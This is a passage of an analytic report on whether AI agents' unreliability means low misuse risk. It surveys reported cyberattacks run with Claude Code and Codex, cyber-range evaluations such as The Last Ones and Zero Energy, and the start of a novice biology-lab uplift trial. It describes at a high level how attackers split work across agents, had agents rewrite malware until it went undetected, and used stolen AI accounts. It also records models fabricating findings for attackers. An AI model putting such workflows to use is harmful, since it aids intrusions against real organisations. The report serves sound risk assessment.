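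Suppose a null trial is 80% likely when danger is low and 60% likely when it is high. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Someone who started at even odds would then calculate:

odds of low danger = 1 × 0.80 / 0.60 ≈ 1.33

That is a probability of about 57%. The trial is evidence of low danger, as the reassuring view holds, but it changes the probability by only seven percentage points.

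The 60% chance of a null result when agents are dangerous can come from two assumptions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that obstacles which don't affect attackers hide the benefit completely. These could be the developers' knowledge of their own code, the need for documentation, or volunteers who withhold the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose also that when nothing hides the benefit, the trial still misses it 20% of the time by chance. The chance of a null result is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%. If the chance of a hidden benefit were only 10%, the chance of a null result would fall to 28%, and the same trial would raise the probability of low danger to 74%. The strength of the inference therefore depends mostly on how much of agents' disappointing performance at work comes from obstacles that don't affect attackers.

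Five null trials would raise the probability from 50% to about 81% if they were independent. But if all five use experts working in their own code, the same obstacle can hide the benefit every time, and the later trials add very little evidence.

Anyone who accepts these numbers also has to raise their estimate of danger when a trial finds that AI helps. That result has a 20% chance if danger is low and a 40% chance if it is high, so it lowers the probability of low danger from 50% to 33%. This is a bigger change than the null trial produced, and in the opposite direction. The doubling of output that He and colleagues found didn't come from a randomised trial, but it should worry anyone who was reassured by METR's 2025 result. It also concerns more recent agents, while a null result from early 2025 is mainly evidence about agents of that time.

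A study would be more informative if a null result were unlikely when agents are dangerous. The table compares three designs, again using illustrative numbers and starting from even odds that agents are dangerous.

| Study that finds no benefit from AI | Chance if danger is low | Chance if danger is high | Likelihood ratio | Probability of low danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts do legitimate work in their own code | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 57% |
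| People attack an unfamiliar simulated target, with one try each | 85% | 40% | 2.1 | 68% |
| The same attack, with retries, cheap checks and months of practice | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |

In the last design, researchers would recruit people with the skills of the attackers they worry about and randomly give some of them a current agent with its safeguards off. The others would get the scripts and search engines that attackers already use, so that the comparison measures uplift. Everyone would attack a copy of a realistic system, and the researchers would record who got in, how long it took and what it cost. Novices and experienced hackers would need separate groups, since the forum evidence suggests that AI helps them differently. Researchers have already run a randomised trial with novices in a biology laboratory, which is much closer to this design than METR's trials.

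Such a study would also have to be large. Suppose that AI raises a novice's chance of breaking in from zero to 5%, which would be alarming if thousands of novices tried it. A trial with 20 novices using AI would have a 36% chance of missing this effect because none of them got in. With 60, the chance would be about 5%.

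## Whether attackers succeed with unreliable agents

Anthropic's account of the campaign suggests that Claude worked less well for the attackers than Tentler implied by asking why a model that frustrates everyone else should work so well for spies. Claude made frequent mistakes and the attackers seem to have failed against most of their targets, but they still got into several organisations.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

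The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". If a handful means three to six, the attackers got into about 10% to 20% of their targets.

The attackers had built software that split each operation into small jobs for separate copies of Claude, tracked its progress, and carried results from one session to the next. Agents working alone tend to lose track of their progress and earlier results, as Bengio and colleagues noted, so ordinary software made up for one of the model's known weaknesses. Most of the hacking tools were standard ones that security testers use, and Claude didn't have to invent new ones.

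*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared this group with hundreds of others that Anthropic had banned. The spies used 30 of the techniques in a standard catalogue of attacks, about as many as dozens of attackers whom Anthropic rated as medium risk. They stood out because their software let Claude link the techniques together.

People did an estimated 10–20% of the work. They chose the targets and decided when to start breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and which data to take. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked through a stolen database for two to six hours, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on the results.

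The attackers needed the reviews because Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Anthropic considers the need to check every claim an obstacle to attacks without any human help.

But checking was quick compared with the work. Suppose only one in ten of the weaknesses Claude reported was real, a figure that is invented and probably too low. If each report took ten minutes to check, the attackers would spend 100 minutes for each real weakness, while Claude would do 10 to 40 hours of work. The attackers could discard the nine false reports, which an insurer couldn't do with nine badly settled claims.

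The attackers succeeded without the reliable work that Tentler doubted, but they needed people who could tell good results from bad ones. Trying a password takes seconds, although each wrong one leaves a failed login that the victim may notice. Someone has to know the subject to recognise that a supposed secret is already public. Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, so its success is little evidence of what a beginner could do with the same agent.

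### One operator and many victims

Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a case that comes closer to testing a beginner. The attacker had put copies of Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex on a server he had broken into. The server's owner noticed, copied the attacker's files and passed them to the security researchers at OALABS, who recovered more than 1,000 sessions. The attacker typically gave Claude a short, vague order and left it to work out how to do it. The files documented break-ins at at least 14 companies.

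OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* identifies the attacker's models as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least a generation behind the leading models at the time.

The operator carelessly revealed his identity to Claude. He asked it to help edit his CV, which gave his full name, location and education, and he later confirmed his home internet address. Although he succeeded in breaking in, he may well have failed at everything he planned to do afterward. Claude wrote estimates of what the stolen data was worth, but Help Net Security reports no evidence in the logs that he made any money.

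Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an earlier extortionist who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal supplied a file of preferred methods but let Claude decide how to get in, what to take and how to word the threats. Claude's first attempts to hide the malware from security software failed, so it tried other techniques.

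The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone paid. If only one of the 17 victims had paid the lowest amount, the criminal would have averaged about $4,400 per victim. That is probably far more than the agent cost to run, so the attacks could have been profitable even if the other 16 failed.

Other attackers don't need to make money, because they want to expose people and can do that by stealing and publishing data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets, stole party donors' and members' records, and built a searchable website where anyone could look up people connected with a political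 movement.

A lone hacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, according to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1*, which relies on research by the firm Gambit Security. Claude Code ran about 75% of the commands sent to the agencies' computers. The hacker typed 1,088 prompts, which produced 5,317 commands, or about five per prompt.

That ratio matters because a person who steps in every few commands doesn't need an agent that can work alone for long. If each command had a 90% chance of being right, five in a row would be right 59% of the time, but 50 in a row only 0.5%. The ratio is an average, though, and some of the hacker's prompts may have set off far longer runs than others.

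Several of these attackers also avoided paying for their agents. The activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on access stolen from Anthropic's customers. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, switched to their victims' AI accounts after breaking in. In the break-even formula, stolen access brings c close to zero, so attacks can be profitable even with a tiny success rate. The attacker still spends time and risks getting caught. The man with the CV evidently underestimated that risk.

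### Failures that attackers could work around

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) is the clearest record of an operation that succeeded despite constant failures. It describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries in less than six weeks. These devices protect the edge of company networks. The attackers used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools.

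The tools worked for their purpose but broke in unusual situations. The AI's instructions were technically accurate, yet the attackers struggled when a network didn't match the plan, and they couldn't repair an exploit that failed. Amazon found that the attackers "largely failed" at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. In their own notes, the attackers recorded repeated failures, many because the victim had installed security updates. When they met a well-defended network, they moved on to an easier one.

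On some of the easier networks, the attackers stole complete databases of user passwords and targeted backup systems. Criminals often target backups before they lock a company's files and demand a ransom, but AWS doesn't report that these attackers went that far.

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on AI logs and files that attackers left behind. One operator had used AI to build a system for stealing passwords and source code from websites. The system had brittle detection, wrong labels and features that didn't work as intended. The operator had collected data from 54 of the 9,180 addresses on the target list.

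In another case, an AI assistant took more than 4,200 actions for a Chinese-speaking operator who wanted to watch streams from private cameras without paying. It tried and failed to take over a server, but it found that some of the recordings were open to anyone who knew where to look, so the operator still got the videos.

Attackers can also automate checking and retrying. Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group had agents monitor whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, other agents altered the malware and tested it again until it went undetected. The easily detected malware that Hutchins described is a weakness for an attacker who tries once, but much less of one for an attacker whose agents can keep rewriting it.

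A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used agents to look for flaws in security products. The agents tested possible exploits on copies of the products in the group's own laboratory, where a failure alerted nobody. One of these systems found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations, and Anthropic describes thefts or break-ins at three of them.

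Retrying didn't always help. A Brazilian Portuguese-speaking operator in the logs that Cisco Talos studied had an AI assistant try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none of them worked. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic tracked wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released yet. The criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model. All of them failed, although the criminal did steal working AI accounts from one of the companies.

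| Operation | What the attacker tried | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activist against political organisations | 42 organisations | At least 14 | 33% or more |
| Chinese state-sponsored espionage | About 30 organisations | A handful | Perhaps 10–20% |
| Theft of passwords and code from websites | A list of 9,180 addresses | 54 | 0.6% |
| Search for an unreleased Claude model | More than a dozen routes | 0 | 0% |
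| Password guessing against one website | About 1.9 million passwords | 0 | 0% |

These rates aren't directly comparable, since an organisation is a much more valuable target than an address on a list. They also include failures that had nothing to do with the AI, such as when a target had no weakness to find. But the two attackers who needed one particular thing didn't get it, while the three who could choose among many targets all got something. This fits the earlier argument that an agent's failures can protect a given target without protecting everyone.

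Speed may also reduce the need for reliability, because attackers who finish quickly don't have to stay hidden for long. In one break-in, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another operation, they collected login data for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work.

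### The failures that nobody publishes

All of these cases became public because somebody found them interesting. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. A company that selects cases this way will mostly publish ones in which the attacker achieved something, so we can't infer attackers' usual success rate from them.

The study by Guru and colleagues covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. If each had only a 1% chance of carrying out a major attack, we should still expect about eight major attacks. That would be enough for an alarming report, even though the other 824 or so accounts achieved nothing comparable.

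Even the 832 accounts are a selection, because Anthropic left out those whose activity it didn't know enough about. Guru and colleagues gave each attacker a risk score, and the share with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score combines the attacker's intentions and skill, the help the model could give, and the actual or potential damage, so these percentages aren't success rates.

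The figures on what the attackers asked for are more reassuring. About 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a network. Writing malware is ordinary programming with a bad purpose, and firms already knew that agents could program. Moving between computers most resembles the espionage campaign, and it was rare, at least until March 2026.

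The critics' complaint about missing evidence still applies to the espionage campaign, but the later evidence is better. OALABS had the attacker's prompts, his tools and the model's reasoning from the computer he used, so its findings don't depend on an AI company's word. Neither do the findings Cisco Talos drew from the logs it recovered. Both groups of security researchers have their own interest in dramatic findings, but they can at least quote what the attackers typed.

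Recovered logs have the opposite bias from published success stories. Researchers get them when an attacker leaves files on somebody else's server or forgets to protect their own, so the logs over-represent careless attackers. AWS also found the campaign it reported because the attackers had left their plans, stolen data and source code on a publicly accessible server. A skilled group that left no files exposed would be missing from this evidence, and perhaps from Anthropic's if it ran a model on its own computers.

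We therefore can't estimate from these cases how often an attacker with an agent succeeds. But a few good counterexamples count heavily against the inference from unreliability to low risk. If attackers needed the reliability that an employer needs, the spies who had to check every claim and the group whose notes recorded so many failures should both have achieved nothing.

### Victims who might have fallen anyway

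A successful attack with AI doesn't prove that the attack would have failed without it. In Amazon's case, the attackers guessed weak or commonly reused passwords on FortiGate devices that lacked multi-factor authentication, and didn't exploit any flaw in the devices. People were guessing passwords on a large scale long before language models, and someone else would probably have broken into some of the 600 devices within the year.

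Cisco Talos describes an operator who broke into hundreds of computers through a file-sharing program, mostly by using its default password, and made them mine cryptocurrency. At the peak, 582 miners were connected, and records confirm that the operator got paid. The operator constantly used AI to run servers, but the recovered conversations don't show that AI helped make the mining tools. One of the few confirmed incomes in these cases may therefore have been earned without any help from AI.

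We would need to know the uplift U, the number of devices attackers reached with AI divided by the number they would have reached without it. The group Amazon described reached 600 devices. If it would have reached 500 without AI, U is 1.2, a modest gain. If it would have reached 60, U is 10. Amazon leans towards a large gain because it thinks the operation would once have needed a much bigger and more skilled team, but nobody has run the comparison.

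Some successes are harder to explain without AI. The activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented weakness in WordPress, a popular website-building system, and the exploit worked on at least four victims' sites. The man in the OALABS case gave such vague instructions that it's hard to see where else the technical knowledge could have come from. These cases suggest that AI let both a capable attacker and a weak one do more than they could have without it, but each case involves only one person.

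None of the operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report depended on a type of attack that defenders had never seen, and several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a human directed every step. According to the company, AI mainly reduces the labour and skill that a campaign takes, which makes victims worth attacking who previously weren't. That is close to what Carlini and colleagues predicted. A victim-by-victim comparison could therefore miss most of the effect, because the uplift may be in how many victims one person can attack in a month.

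### Adoption by ordinary criminals

If agents were this useful to attackers in general, we might expect criminals to discuss them much more than they do. Hughes and colleagues used a language model to sort their AI-related forum threads, and it classified 97.3% as not about coding or hacking with AI. They estimated that about a fifth of the remaining 2,603 were also irrelevant. That leaves roughly 2,100 threads in three years, although the model may have missed some.

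They also doubt that chatbots will replace the forums as a place where new hackers learn. Newcomers go there for company and a sense of belonging as well as technical knowledge, and a chatbot that explains malware offers only the knowledge.

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a fraud business take up AI. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on Dread, a dark web forum, up to January 2026. They sorted the communities by stage of fraud, from technical tools and stolen data to robbing bank accounts and laundering the proceeds. Generative AI had spread quickly through the communities where people learn and share methods, but had barely reached the stages where they carry out the fraud and get the money.

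This pattern fits the cases of attackers who broke in but gained little. In discussing money mules, Herley argued that stealing passwords is easier than turning them into cash, and on this evidence AI has mostly helped with the easier part. One ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000, the kind companies pay to people who report security flaws, from two companies the group had broken into and extorted.

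Forum posts only show what people choose to discuss, though, and professional money launderers may have good reasons not to discuss their methods. Police figures give a different impression. Sundriyal and colleagues cite the FBI, which received over 22,000 complaints of AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with reported losses of more than $893 million. That is about 5% of the $16.6 billion that Americans lost to all cyber-enabled crime in 2024. "AI-enabled" doesn't mean that an agent ran the fraud, and the total includes a scam's losses whether AI was essential to it or only polished its emails.

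Sources disagree about which attackers benefit from AI. Cisco Talos found that skill largely determined what attackers got out of it. Novices could build malicious projects that technically worked but couldn't improve them, while experts built highly effective systems. One experienced bulk emailer with little programming ability had AI build an entire mailing platform. The signature meant to prove where its messages came from failed every day covered by the logs, and the AI spent much of its time fixing problems caused by its own earlier changes.

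Guru and colleagues, by contrast, found that an attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. The two findings may be compatible. Claude graded attackers' skill from their prompts and tool use, while the rest of the score reflects their aims, how far the model could help, and any damage. A beginner can ask for something very dangerous and get a lot of help, yet end up with nothing that works. The results Talos found in the logs seem more useful than the scores for judging harm, though Talos doesn't report how many novices failed.

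So the typical criminal probably gets disappointing results, much as the typical firm did in the early productivity evidence. This is reassuring about how many people can quickly become hackers, but less so about total harm, because the damage in a year depends on everyone who succeeds, not on the median user. Adoption was also growing quickly when this evidence ended. The Dread data stop in January 2026, just as criminals on other forums were starting to use Claude.

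Sometimes an operation fails even though the AI produces what it was asked for. In the same September report, Anthropic describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to produce at least 8,913 political articles in about 20 languages for a network of invented news sites. Most of the articles drew hardly any real readers, a problem that more reliable writing wouldn't have fixed.

One kind of fraud does depend on agents being good at ordinary work. Anthropic found that North Korean operatives were using Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at technology companies, with the salaries intended to fund the country's weapons programmes. They appeared unable to do basic technical tasks or write professional messages without it. Employers hold their work to the same standard as other programmers' work, so unreliability that hampers honest programmers will hamper the operatives too.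 Evidence about agents' productivity therefore measures almost exactly what these attackers need, and each improvement in agents' work makes the fraud easier to sustain.

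## Whether agents that often fail can complete long intrusions

In most of the real operations, a person chose the targets, checked the findings or took over when the agent got stuck. An agent working alone has to get through dozens of steps that depend on earlier ones, so within computing, unreliability should protect people most from long intrusions into a single network. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI systems couldn't reliably carry out such attacks. Two months later, a model completed one in a test.

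### Results on The Last Ones

The test was The Last Ones, a cyber range from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that imitates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). To get there, it must map the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move from one computer to the next and reverse-engineer programs.

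AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent gets standard hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per try. Software condenses the record of the agent's earlier work so that it can keep going.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step attack. It finished in 3 of 10 tries and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished in 2 of 10 tries, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

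In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 tries. It also finished 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The earlier version had failed that range because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

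| Model on The Last Ones | Reported | Tries completed | Implied average success per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 | 95.1% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 96.3% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 98.4% |

### How small gains per step add up

The last column assumes that all 32 steps are independent and equally hard. An agent with a chance p of getting past each step then completes the attack with probability p^32, so:

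p = (completion rate)^(1/32)

If an agent completes 3 in 10 runs of a 32-step intrusion, its average chance p of getting past each step is 0.3^(1/32), or about 96.3%. For 6 in 10, p is about 98.4%. Reducing the average chance of failing at a step from 3.7% to 1.6% was therefore enough to double the completion rate. A step counts as passed however many attempts it takes within the run, so p is higher than the agent's single-attempt reliability.

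The next table shows how much small differences in p matter.

| Chance of getting past each step | Completes 32 steps | Completes 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 96.3% | 30% | 2% |
| 98.4% | 60% | 20% |
| 99% | 72% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 85% | 61% |

An agent that succeeds at 90% of steps rarely completes an attack of 32 steps, but one that succeeds at 99% completes most of them. As agents improve, someone who looks only at completed attacks would therefore see almost none for a long time and then a rapid rise. This is the main reason to be careful about taking reassurance from failures at long tasks, since agents can keep failing until shortly before they start to succeed. Length still protects people, because at the per-step success rate of the newer Mythos Preview, an attack of 100 steps would fail four times out of five.

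Each figure comes from only ten tries. Six successes in ten is consistent with a true completion rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%. That range overlaps with the range for three in ten, so some of the apparent improvement could be luck.

The steps also don't seem to be equally hard. If every step carried the same 3.7% risk of failure and a run ended at the first step the agent couldn't get past, the earlier Mythos Preview would have completed about 18 steps on average, but it completed 22. Its seven unfinished runs must have reached about step 18 on average, whereas equal risks would have stopped them at about step 12. It probably got through the early steps easily and then stalled at a few harder ones. If so, a model that learns to do those few steps could go from rarely finishing to usually finishing without improving much at anything else.

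AISI points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that an agent may stall because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't keep a long plan together. How far the agent got doesn't show which was the cause. The token budget also matters, since models were still making progress when they reached 100 million tokens. A run of that size cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, so an attacker could easily afford a longer one.

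AISI's tests on shorter tasks give some idea of how long agents' failures at long attacks might remain reassuring. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert takes, was doubling every 4.7 months. The previous November, it had estimated eight months. If the chance of failure is the same at every step, halving it doubles the length of attack an agent can complete at a given success rate. If that length doubled every 4.7 months, agents would complete 100-step attacks as often as they had completed 32-step attacks about eight months earlier. This is a rough guide, partly because only six of the tasks took experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than the trend, and Mythos Preview completed all six of the long tasks every time.

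Developers can delay attackers by keeping their strongest models from the public, but other models catch up. The downloadable model GLM-5.2 got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out less than seven months earlier, and a full run cost about $46. Anyone can download such a model, remove its safeguards and run it where no company can monitor it. AISI estimated that downloadable models trail the leading ones by four to seven months. If that gap held for Mythos Preview, downloadable models would match its April results between August and November 2026, but AISI warns that they may not repeat that model's unusually large jump.

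### A network with no planted way in

The designers of The Last Ones put flaws in it for agents to find. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and planted no route through it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate groups of Windows systems, for the simulated company's general business, its management and its research. Their protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a special workstation for administrators and software that watches each computer for attacks.

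The agents started without a login. Their only instruction was to gain control of the research systems by recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run (11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra). They formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had never seen models do in its ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

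GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the same range. Sol was OpenAI's flagship model in July, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated eight weeks later. Any reassurance from testing Sol on Zero Energy in July would have been justified for about two months. AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so its failures may partly reflect the test conditions.

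Zero Energy also lets us check directly whether poor work implies low danger, because other researchers have tested the same models at ordinary work. GPT-6 Astra completed 20.8% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard, and in Hong's tests GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Anyone who used either result to predict how well these models would carry out a long intrusion would have badly underestimated them.

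The comparison is imperfect because many of the freelance projects have nothing to do with computer security, and Zero Energy is only one network. Twelve successes in twelve tries are also compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76%. But the gap is much too wide for chance to explain, and we should expect such a gap if average results at work measure something other than what an intruder needs.

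The result fits the conditional view better than it may seem to, because Zero Energy clearly met only two of the six conditions under which unreliability protects people. Those two were that the attack took many steps that depended on earlier ones, and that no skilled person was there to fix the agent's mistakes. But the agent could usually see whether a technique had given it access, retry easily, and act conspicuously without anyone cutting off its access, so the length of the attack offered little protection.

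### What simulated networks leave out

AISI describes The Last Ones and Cooling Tower as small, undefended networks where the attacker already has initial access. They have no security staff, and an agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security team, so it didn't test whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access. The network was small and had no cloud systems or real users. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation.

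A mistake in the setup also helped the agents by letting them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They reached protected systems without first breaking into outward-facing computers, so AISI treats the test as one in which the attacker already has a foothold. The next version will test breaking into the network separately from moving around inside it.

An alert defender could greatly lower these success rates. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones carried a 3% chance that someone would notice the intruder and shut them out. The agent would go unnoticed through the whole attack only 38% of the time (0.97^32), which would cut the newer Mythos Preview's completion rate from 60% to about 23%. Repeated attempts at a difficult step would make discovery more likely, so an agent that finishes by trying many things at each step may do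 much worse on a watched network than its score suggests. Even at 23%, the attacker would succeed on roughly one in every four or five such networks, at perhaps a few hundred dollars a try.

The tests have other limits that make them understate what an attacker could do with the agents. No human steered the agents, and AISI expects that human guidance, better software around the model or a bigger budget could improve the results. However, AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards off, and the public versions are harder to misuse.

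Agents have also got into real networks. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. So at least some real defences are no harder to get past than simulated ones, although a few accidents don't show what share of companies an agent could enter.

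By late September, software makers were issuing security updates at a record rate, but cyberattacks had not risen comparably. Sceptics can reasonably cite this in their favour. Dave Chismon of the NCSC nevertheless expected attacks to increase, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

### Which score answers which question

Agents did less well on other long tests, at least in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence in June, including scores on CyScenarioBench, a test from the security company Irregular in which an agent has to complete a whole attack. Claude Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs, Mythos Preview completed 29.2%, and Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed none. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes FrontierCyber,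 a suite the company has since added, which uses ordinary commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws.

Epoch AI's review also shows how differently evaluators count success:

| Evaluator | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | The Last Ones | Average steps completed on one try, or share of tries completed |
| Irregular | CyScenarioBench | Share of single tries completed |
| OpenAI | Web applications with known flaws | Average success on one try |
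| OpenAI | Exercises from hacking competitions | pass@12 |
| OpenAI | 15 internal cyber ranges | pass@16 |
| Anthropic | 405 smart contracts | pass@8 |

A reader who saw only one of Mythos Preview's scores on The Last Ones might think the model was fairly good, mediocre or almost certain to succeed, depending on the metric. In its April results, it completed 69% of the steps on average and finished 30% of its tries. If the tries were independent, its chance of at least one success in eight tries (pass@8) would be about 94%.

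For an attacker who gets one try at each victim, the relevant score is the share of tries an agent completes. It estimates how many of a hundred similar networks the agent would compromise if it attacked each once, and how likely it would be to succeed in a single attempt on one particular network.

Pass@k is a better measure of what a patient attacker could do, because it shows whether the model can succeed at all. It is therefore also suitable for deciding whether a model needs strong safeguards. But an agent can have a high pass@16 even if it is very weak on each try. An agent with an independent 5% chance of success on each try at every range would have a pass@16 of 56%. An agent that always succeeded at 56% of the ranges and never at the others would get about the same score, but it would be far more dangerous to a company that an attacker can target only once. Failing all 16 tries also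 doesn't rule out that an agent can succeed, since an agent with a 17% chance of success on each try would still fail all 16 about 5% of the time.

The average number of steps an agent completes is most useful for judging how much work it could save a human attacker. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but it got halfway on average, and an expert who did the difficult step where it stalled might have been able to hand the attack back to it. The average is a misleading measure of completed attacks, because an agent can do half the steps every time without ever stealing anything.

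AISI estimates the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, a success rate that employers are more likely to need than most attackers are. If hacking tasks resemble METR's software tasks, an attacker who accepts a 50% success rate can attempt tasks four to six times as long.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into a single index, on which Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Most of these tests measure how well a model writes an exploit for a flaw, and they provide less evidence about whether it can find the flaw. The evidence for a sudden jump in finding flaws is weaker.

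The best example is curl, a widely audited library of code that other programs use to transfer data. Its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in it, but only one was real, and that one was of low severity. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already so good at finding flaws that they had left little for Mythos Preview to find, though a sceptic could take the result as proof that Mythos Preview was overrated.

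A modest result on curl is good news for its users. If careful checking has removed nearly all of curl's flaws, running the agent a thousand more times won't help an attacker much, however high its pass@k is elsewhere. But the result is much weaker evidence about software that nobody has checked so thoroughly. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview to secure their software. Some of that increase probably came from spending on the search, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits. It doesn't matter to an attacker whether the model or the money caused the increase, but the attacker does need to find a flaw before the defender repairs it.

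## Whether failure in the laboratory is evidence of low biological risk

The inference from unreliable AI to low risk should be strongest in biology. Making a biological weapon takes a long series of physical steps, and a beginner often can't tell when one has gone wrong. Aum Shinrikyo failed to make such a weapon despite having plenty of money and staff.

The evidence is also more direct than METR's trials with programmers. Researchers have had beginners attempt harmless versions of tasks needed to make a dangerous virus, working in a real laboratory. If AI doesn't help people there, it's harder to argue that the study measured the wrong thing.

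### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the largest such trial between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

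The participants received only safety training for the laboratory. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked, and the scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time.

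Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task:

| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
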